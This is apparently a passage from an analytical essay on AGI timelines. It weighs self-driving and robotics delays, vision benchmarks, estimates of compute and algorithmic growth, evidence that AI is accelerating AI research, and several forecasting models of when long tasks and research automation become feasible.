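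California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, although Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction closure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that people expect such cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. Proving that their fatality rate is a tenth of the human rate would take at least 2.4 billion miles of driving, or 18 years at Waymo's latest pace in California.

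Cost is a third explanation. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. In California, Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Remote staff helped the cars about once every 200 miles, and Hubbard found that this rate had not improved since the previous quarter. Collisions per mile, including minor ones, fell by about 40% over the same period.

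Rare situations probably explain most of the early delay, since self-driving cars that drove into fire scenes would have been unacceptable under almost any standard. Standards and cost explain more of the limits in 2026. Neither explanation requires the work to grow exponentially with the number of complications, but the delay shows how long the last part of a task can take after an impressive demonstration.

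Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine days after California's freeway ban took effect. That sequence fits Moravec's paradox much better than the view of some sceptics, who argue that if AI still struggles with a job as routine as driving, it must be much further from doing science.

### What robots gain from more data

Robots have far less data to learn from than large language models do. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimated that Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot recordings, held about 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text used to train large language models. Closing that gap would take about 18 doublings of the robot data.

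Developers have since collected more data. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into movements, leading systems now train on 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data. A child is awake for about 20,000 hours before turning five. Some developers add recordings of people, which are cheaper to make. *UniWAM* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on about 10,000 hours of data, half from robots and half from human hands.

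Robot data is scarce partly because somebody usually has to pay for it, whereas people write text for their own reasons. A thousand robots working eight hours a day could record 20,000 hours of data in two and a half days, although many of those hours might be too repetitive to be of much use for training.

*Teach and Grow* (2026) summarises large experiments in which robots learned by imitating demonstrations. Their performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of demonstrations, environments and kinds of object, and demonstrations in new conditions often helped more than further demonstrations in the same conditions. This is evidence against exponential growth in the data needed, but high reliability can still require many more demonstrations under a power law. If the failure rate falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations, cutting it from 10% to 0.1% takes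 10,000 times as many.

*The Curse of Precision* (2026) gives the sceptics better evidence. In three simple tasks (inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball), the failure rate again fell as a power law as the data increased. But the logarithm of the number of demonstrations needed rose linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the tolerance the task allows and c is a constant fitted to each task. If halving the margin P − c multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 10, a second halving multiplies it by another 100, and a third by another 10,000.

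This growth is faster than exponential, and it comes from requiring more precision rather than from adding joints or objects. It may also depend on the method, since a robot that feels its way into a hole might need fewer demonstrations than one that copies movements. A factory can sometimes avoid the problem by bevelling the edge of the hole.

*Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (2025) argues that extending learned systems to more robots, tasks and environments dramatically increases the data they need. It recommends building in knowledge of physics so that robots don't have to learn all of it from examples.

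A learned simulator, or world model, predicts what a robot's camera would see after each action. The robot can use it to practise without wearing out its motors or breaking cups, and to compare several plans before moving. But the simulator also needs robot data. The main public source for *WALL-SS* (2026) is a set of about a million recordings from more than 100 robots. The model's training data also include interventions and recoveries, which matter because a simulator trained only on successes may not be able to predict what happens when a grip fails. Simulated practice can get more training out of scarce recordings, but it can't reliably teach a robot about materials or accidents that the recordings leave out.

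### How well models see

Models don't need a body to be tested on vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. That share partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions, because they kept only starting questions that at least one model had got wrong.

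Models are particularly weak at counting. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the eight models evaluated before GPT-6 Astra was added all failed the same 16% of questions in every run, including 62% of the counting questions.

On other visual tasks, models do better than people. *FlowBench* (2026) contains questions about where objects are after something in a scene has moved. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, while people correctly answered 87%. On questions such as how many objects are nearby, the scores were 86% and 71%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

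Larger models may fix many of the remaining errors, but probably not all. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the performance of five series of models and estimated the error that would remain if model size and image detail grew without limit. For perception tasks, this error was close to zero in 72% of the fits but at least 20% in another 20% of them. The remaining error was high more often for reasoning about images, in 33% of fits, so perception isn't always the harder part for a machine.

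### If AGI means cognitive work only

If AGI is defined by cognitive tasks, it has to be able to make a surgeon's diagnosis but not to perform most of the operation. Under this definition, the shortage of robot data and the difficulty of precise movement have little direct effect on when AGI arrives.

Visual perception still counts, because architects, radiologists and anyone who reads a chart depend on it. Self-driving also remains relevant, because the hard part is seeing and judging rather than steering. Its long delay suggests that AI could also be slow to take over cognitive jobs in which a rare mistake can be disastrous. The delay is weaker evidence about work that someone can check before it does harm, or work that an AI can spend hours on, whereas a car in traffic has a fraction of a second to react.

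If AGI must also do physical jobs, its date depends heavily on robots, and it could come years after an AI that can do nearly all desk work. Such an AI might shorten the gap by designing better robots and simulators, but it would still have to wait for factories to build the machines and for experiments to finish. Physical delays may also slow ASI, even if it is defined only by cognitive tasks, because it has to outperform large organisations that learn a great deal from their own laboratories and factories.

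## Estimating how fast compute and algorithms improve

If the compute a task requires grows exponentially with the task's size, that delays AGI only if the supply of compute grows too slowly to keep up. Supply is usually measured as effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The budget formula used tenfold growth a year to keep the arithmetic easy, and Genewein and colleagues estimate about the same rate from historical data.

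### The parts of effective compute

Their estimate is the product of three growth rates.

| Part | Growth per year | What researchers track |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.5 times | Computation that a dollar buys |
| Investment | 2.5 times | Dollars spent on computing hardware |
| Algorithms | 3 times | Computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance |
| Effective compute | 11.25 times, rounded down to 10 | The product of the three |

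The hardware rate has held for about sixty years and the investment rate for about ten. Together they imply that physical computation grows 3.75-fold a year, which is close to the roughly fourfold annual growth in the computation developers use for the largest training runs.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because it isn't sold in units. Researchers instead choose a level of performance and track how much computation reaching it takes over time. In 2012, for example, a neural network called AlexNet set a record for classifying ImageNet photographs. The computation needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small improvements. At that rate, ten years of better algorithms have the same effect as about 59,000 times more hardware.

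Errors in the three rates also multiply. If each rate could be off by 20% in either direction, effective compute could be growing from about 6-fold to 19-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues consider tenfold growth conservative because most published estimates are higher.

### Why estimates of algorithmic gains differ

The threefold rate also appears in a 2024 paper on language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and mainly cover pretraining, so they leave out most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

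A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure capability more broadly. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no single one can compare old models with new ones. The researchers put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale by fitting

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both. From this scale, the researchers estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

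MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. For each level on an index of model capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median line implies a 16-fold gain per year, and a subjectively weighted average across levels implies about 60-fold. It forecasts a 20-fold gain for the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure will be between 2 and 200.

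A commenter on the forum version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objects that a few inefficient models drive this result. Developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods in Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Suppose a model uses ten times as much computation as the best methods of its day require, and those methods then improve threefold in a year. The next efficient model to reach the same level will use 30 times less computation, but only a factor of three will have come from new progress.

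Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on a stronger model's answers. The high figures therefore help predict how soon cheaper models will match today's best. But AGI requires capabilities that no model has yet, so the rates of three to six are more relevant to predicting it.

Even those estimates may be too high if "algorithms" means only the learning method itself. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), whose author disclaims expertise in the subject, estimates that changes to the learning method have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That estimate excludes the adoption of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Many of the other gains came from better training data, software tuned to particular chips, and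 methods for handling long texts. The gains from tuning are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithmic improvements hardly help small models but help large ones a lot. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces much of the measured gain in language models to two such changes. One was the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted in 2022.

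This can make algorithms seem to improve when nobody has changed them. Suppose the Transformer was five times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and is 50 times as efficient at 2025 scale. A developer who adopted it in 2018 and then only bought more chips would appear to have gained another tenfold in efficiency from algorithms.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a small test of the same idea on a cut-down version of GPT-2. Three techniques that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, while published estimates for techniques that need large scale are 10- to 50-fold or more. The test model had only 165 million parameters, however, and the team relied partly on published accounts to decide which techniques needed scale.

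The three growth rates are therefore linked. If investment slows, developers get less compute than they expected and also lose some of the algorithmic gains that larger models would have brought. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Because compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the two growth rates must be proportional, so time horizons would take twice as long to double if compute grew half as fast. Their assumptions rule out runaway progress from software alone.

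How much this distorts current estimates depends on how often developers measure progress. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. With 10²⁵ operations, however, the new methods only match what the old ones would achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months. If so, scale grows little between measurements and the distortion is small, though over a decade it could be large.

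Developers can still make big gains with limited hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most useful techniques work best at scale, so it needed a lot of hardware to benefit from them.

### How little computation recent Claude models used

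Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. Many used far fewer, according to its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, in a statement reported in Chinese (机器之心, 2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that these totals include reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

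A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cost a little over $80 million. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic was spending on computation at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A typical model's final training run is evidently a tiny part of this spending, most of which presumably goes to experiments, data generation and answering customers' requests.

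The disclosure makes algorithms look more important and training compute less important. It also casts doubt on outside estimates of algorithmic progress, which depend on guesses about how much compute each model used. Kaplan writes that public guesses have typically been too high. If they were more inflated for recent models than for older ones, the true efficiency gains were larger than outsiders calculated.

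But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

### What could slow supply

Investment is the part of compute growth that can most easily reach a limit. An industry that spent 1% of the world's economic output and increased its spending 2.5-fold a year would need nearly all of that output after five years. Anthropic's spending has grown even faster, about fourfold a year, and three more years at that rate would take it from $40 billion to $2.6 trillion. Investors will pay for rapid growth only while they expect revenue to follow. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought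 in. Companies can borrow to cover the gap, but they can't keep widening it forever.

Data centres also need electricity and land. If computation grows fourfold a year, electricity use must grow too unless chips become four times as efficient each year. Local opposition can delay construction even when developers have the money. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Developers can build elsewhere, so local opposition is more likely to raise costs and cause delays than to stop growth.

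Data could run short as well. If developers enlarge models and datasets in equal proportion, quadrupling compute requires twice the data, so quadrupling it every year for ten years requires about 1,000 times as much. People don't write that much new text. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations need less data, and developers can pay experts for better examples or have models generate their own.

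If investment slowed, improvements in hardware and algorithms would still produce growth. The table below shows the effect of several assumptions, all with hardware improving 1.5-fold a year.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 2.5-fold, algorithms improve 6-fold | 22.5 times | 5.8 million times |
| Spending grows 2.5-fold, algorithms improve 3-fold | 11.25 times | 180,000 times |
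| Spending stays flat, algorithms improve 3-fold | 4.5 times | 1,800 times |
| Spending stays flat, algorithms improve 2-fold | 3 times | 243 times |

The last row covers the case where algorithmic gains depend on scale and disappear when spending stops growing. Supply still grows exponentially in that case, but over five years it grows only about 1/740 as much as in the second row.

Research may also get harder, because the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more people and more experiments. Davidson describes this with r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. This ratio matters most once AI can do all the research, because better algorithms then supply more researchers. Progress can then accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips if r is above 1, but diminishing returns slow it if r is below 1.

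### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence on this feedback comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, and its main measurement was an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

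That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

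METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and the growth rates above can illustrate the reasoning. With physical computation growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute normally grows 12-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' growth into one, a factor of 12 × 12 = 144. If physical computation still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to improve 36-fold that year, which normally takes more than three years. Under Cotra's own assumptions, algorithms would have to progress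 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal.

Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and AI speeds up only the labour, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the remaining ideas are harder to find, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

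Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computers too. In the formula Tadepalli uses,

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

tripling the pace through labour alone takes 7.4 times the labour. If research compute triples as well, three times the labour is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. This matters for forecasts because AI labour can grow quickly as models improve, while research compute has to be bought and installed. The argument is plausible, but an incentive to buy research compute isn't a measurement of how much Anthropic added. Its total spending on computation grew about fourfold a year over the whole period from 2023, which doesn't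 show that research compute has recently grown faster than before.

The forum writer nostalgebraist suggests instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may have received the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI did, a year later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on Epoch's general index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, the faster pace wouldn't be evidence that AI was improving itself, and there would be less reason to expect another doubling.

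OpenAI's data are harder to explain this way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of code after pretraining alone. The models' error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't have caused this directly. But the recent trend covers only a few models and one kind of text, and the faster fall could come from more computation, better data or AI's help with research.

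Evidence from researchers' daily work gives lower figures. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some colleagues disagree. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI but that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour and progress also depends on other inputs.

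Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may differ in how they use AI or measure progress. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the industry suggests that a doubling at Anthropic shouldn't yet be applied to other companies.

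### Errors in adding up the gains

The most common mistake is to count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and use falls to 40%. Engineers then fix the bottleneck and bring use back to 60%, which they could fairly call a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But a forecaster who multiplies that improvement by the full increase in chips overstates the company's progress, because the company uses its chips no more efficiently than at the start.

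Falling costs can mislead in the same way. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. A recent open project called nanochat matches its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The same writer suggests how the saving might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Rough factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5 |
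| Better training data | 8 |

These factors are guesses that multiply to 600. Over seven years, the total saving is about 2.5-fold a year, or about 1.9-fold without the sixfold hardware gain. Calling the total saving algorithmic progress and then multiplying it by hardware growth would count the hardware gain twice.

Prices for using models are an even worse guide to training costs. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 13-fold a year. But competition cuts prices without improving efficiency, and developers also train small, cheap models on the answers of large ones. A small model trained this way may cost very little to run, but that price doesn't show what it cost to train the large model it depends on.

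Finally, a multiplier measured on an old task may not apply to a new one. AlexNet's successors need far less computation to recognise the same photographs, but no amount of extra computation would have turned AlexNet into a model that writes software. For capabilities like that, we can't calculate how much less computation is needed than before, because the earlier methods could not have produced them at all.

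## Combining cost and supply in a forecast

A forecast needs a starting point, a target, a cost law and a growth rate for supply. The starting point here is the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found on software tasks with checkable answers, and the target is a 2,000-hour task, about a working year. Suppose today's budget is just enough for the 27-hour task. The wait for the longer one is then

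years = log(cost of the 2,000-hour task / cost of the 27-hour task) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

| How cost grows with length | Cost of the longer task relative to the shorter | Wait at tenfold yearly growth | Wait at fourfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 74 times | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| As the square | about 5,500 times | 3.7 years | 6.2 years |
| Doubles with every added 27 hours | about 10²² times | 22 years | 37 years |

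The form of the cost law matters much more than the exact growth rate. If effective compute grows fourfold a year instead of tenfold, each wait is about two-thirds longer. Replacing the proportional law with the exponential one makes the wait nearly twelve times as long. To shorten the exponential wait to 1.9 years, effective compute would have to grow about 600-billion-fold a year, which no plausible investment could achieve.

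The starting point also matters less. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allows a true horizon of anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Across that range, the wait under the proportional law is between 1.5 and 2.2 years, and the exponential wait barely changes.

### Inferring the cost law from past progress

If cost grows as some power of length, past growth rates reveal the power:

power = log(yearly growth in effective compute) / log(yearly growth in time horizon)

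A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. Effective compute also grows about tenfold a year, so the power is about 1, and the effective compute a task needs is roughly proportional to its length. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives three doubling times for earlier periods, which lead to different powers. The table assumes tenfold annual growth in effective compute for every period.

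| Period | Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly growth | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 1.7 |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times | 1.2 |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times | 1.0 |

In 2024, this calculation would have implied that the effective compute needed grows almost as the square of task length. The change since then could mean that better training has reduced the compute needed for long tasks relative to short ones, or that effective compute has been growing more than tenfold a year. If it now grows 100-fold a year, the latest exponent is 2, close to the 2024 result.

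This uncertainty doesn't affect a simple extrapolation. Going from 27 to 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or 1.9 years at the current pace, whatever combination of cost and supply produced that pace. The power matters to anyone who expects growth in supply to change.

The record is also evidence against a purely exponential cost law. If cost doubled with every fixed number of added hours, steady growth in supply would lengthen the horizon by the same number of hours every year. Instead, the horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about an hour in March 2025, and then gained 26 hours in the next 20 months.

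However, an exponential cost could be too small to notice at 27 hours. Suppose cost is proportional to task length but also doubles with every additional 100 hours, perhaps because undetected mistakes accumulate. The doubling raises the cost of a 27-hour task by only 21%, which would be too little to detect given the uncertainty in METR's data. Between 27 and 2,000 hours, it multiplies the cost by a further 870,000, and the wait becomes 7.8 years instead of 1.9. Only measurements on much longer tasks can rule out an exponential cost like this.

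### What the 2,000-hour example leaves out

All of this evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so cost may grow more steeply with task length where feedback is scarce. Nguyen and Fithian also found that multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, which is another reason to doubt that cost grows as a single power of task length, even within software.

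Records of real work give a lower starting point. The 46% success rate that Udinmwen reports for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours. Starting the example at three hours instead of 27 lengthens the proportional wait from 1.9 to 2.8 years.

The pace of improvement on this work is harder to judge. In March the same success rate was 23%. On the Weibull curve that roughly fits OpenAI's records (k = 0.45), the rise from 23% to 46% means the horizon grew about fourfold in seven months, doubling every 3.4 months. That is close to METR's figure, although OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period. But Naam found that the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly. He also calculates that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, put the 80% horizon at 111 times OpenAI's actual figure. Agents may be getting better at occasionally completing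 long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

Requiring dependability adds to the wait, because an agent that succeeds at 99% of year-long tasks needs a 50% horizon much longer than a year. Even if cost is only proportional to task length, the extra wait at tenfold annual growth under the three success curves discussed earlier is 1.8 years (half-life), 2.0 years (METR's curve with c = 1) or 3.7 years (Weibull with k = 0.5).

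An AI that met this standard in software still might not be an AGI, because it might write an operating system but be poor at running a school or deciding which research question deserves a year's work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats the two milestones as far apart. It forecast that AI systems would reach horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but it put the probability of fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%.

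### From Cotra's 2020 model to METR's

Forecasting models also have to assume something about how cost rises with difficulty. An influential early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI as

computation per second of experience × effective horizon length × number of training samples

The effective horizon length is how much experience, measured in seconds, a model must process on average before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is about a second if the model predicts the next word, and could be months if the model runs a business. (It is unrelated to the effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues.)

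Cotra considered horizons from about one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cost in this model is proportional to the horizon, so the full range raises it by a factor of a billion, which is only nine years of tenfold annual growth. Cotra first put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, then moved it to about 2040 in 2022. Since then, models trained largely to predict the next token have learned to do work that takes people hours. Developers evidently don't need long feedback on every training sample, though they may still need some for open-ended work.

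METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) drops task length altogether. It asks what share f of AI research and development AI systems can do, and links that share to effective compute E:

f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)ᵛ

Here E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The model assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation then requires about 1,000 to 240 million times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would take 3 to 8.4 years.

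The model reaches 99% automation sooner than the slower of these figures would imply, because automation speeds up the research that produces better algorithms. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI does 90% of the work, the same staff can put ten times as much labour into each remaining task. Diminishing returns and the need for experiments reduce the benefit. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032, and in most runs research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's.

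The assumption most relevant to combinatorial cost is the power law in the formula. A sceptic could argue that the last few percent of research tasks have the most unusual combinations of requirements, so the compute needed to automate them rises much faster. In the model, this would mean a larger value of 1/v. METR found that the median date moves to 2036 only if 1/v exceeds about 3.6, a value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times the effective compute. But the parameters are mostly educated guesses, the work took about 15 hours, and there is too little data from before 2026 to test the model.

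### The AI Futures Model and its November update

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has a more detailed model with 33 parameters. It originally used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) identifies two large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier.

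The disagreement matters more for distant targets. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Target horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 million hours | 2.4 years | 4.6 years | 9.8 years |

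If each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, the horizon passes every finite length within three years. According to METR, changing this one assumption can move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Data on tasks of up to 27 hours are hardly enough to determine whether doublings will speed up in this way.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They track uplift minus one, so that no help counts as zero, and use its doubling time to extrapolate to the level expected of an automated coder. This avoids guessing a task length, but depends on knowing how much AI helps engineers today, which companies often learn by asking their staff.

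In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest change in the group's forecasts came in November, after METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than AGI, will arrive before 2028.

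They compared several methods of forecasting when AI would become a superhuman researcher. If AI's research judgment keeps improving at its recent pace, this happens by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, and a later date if the runs must also match a smaller acceleration in May.

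These methods agree fairly well, but they rely on overlapping evidence, most of it about one company. The model also failed to anticipate the November result. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given an acceleration this large less than a 4% chance. The forecasters reasonably conclude that progress is faster than they thought, but a model that matches the present only in its most unusual runs may also be wrong about the future.

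### How a compute slowdown delays long tasks

The AI Futures forecast assumes that nothing substantial slows development. Whitfill and colleagues used their model to examine how a slowdown in compute investment could slow it. The model treats the time horizon as a power of effective compute.

They tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizon that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. Correcting for inefficient training raised this to 95%. The fit covers a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, though the largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicts. The evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on release dates, but most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

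OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, implied that its compute would grow at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On the older trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. Slower compute growth would delay that to 2033. It would delay a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by seven years, because more of the progress towards it would come after the slowdown.

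The same effect appears in the 2,000-hour example. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year for two years, and then each tenfold increase takes twice as long.

| How cost grows with length | Wait without a slowdown | Wait with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| As the square | 3.7 years | 5.5 years |
| Doubles with every added 27 hours | 22 years | 42 years |

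A slowdown after 2028 therefore matters a great deal if cost grows exponentially with task length, but hardly at all if cost is proportional to length and the current pace continues until then. Whitfill and colleagues may overstate the delay, because their model rules out runaway progress from software alone.

### What the sceptics' forecasts depend on

Few of the most detailed forecasts that AGI is far off rest on combinatorial cost. In one of the most pessimistic, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and got 0.4%. Five of the steps are inventing the algorithms (60%), making AI learn faster than people (40%), running it for under $25 an hour (16%), building cheap robots (60%) and greatly expanding the production of chips and power (46%). The other five are avoiding long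 delays from regulation, AI's own advice, war, pandemics and depression.

The forecast is pessimistic largely because it defines success as AI that does nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. The probabilities of its first two steps alone multiply to 24%. An AGI that does only cognitive work would not need robots, and it could exist before it was cheap or widespread.

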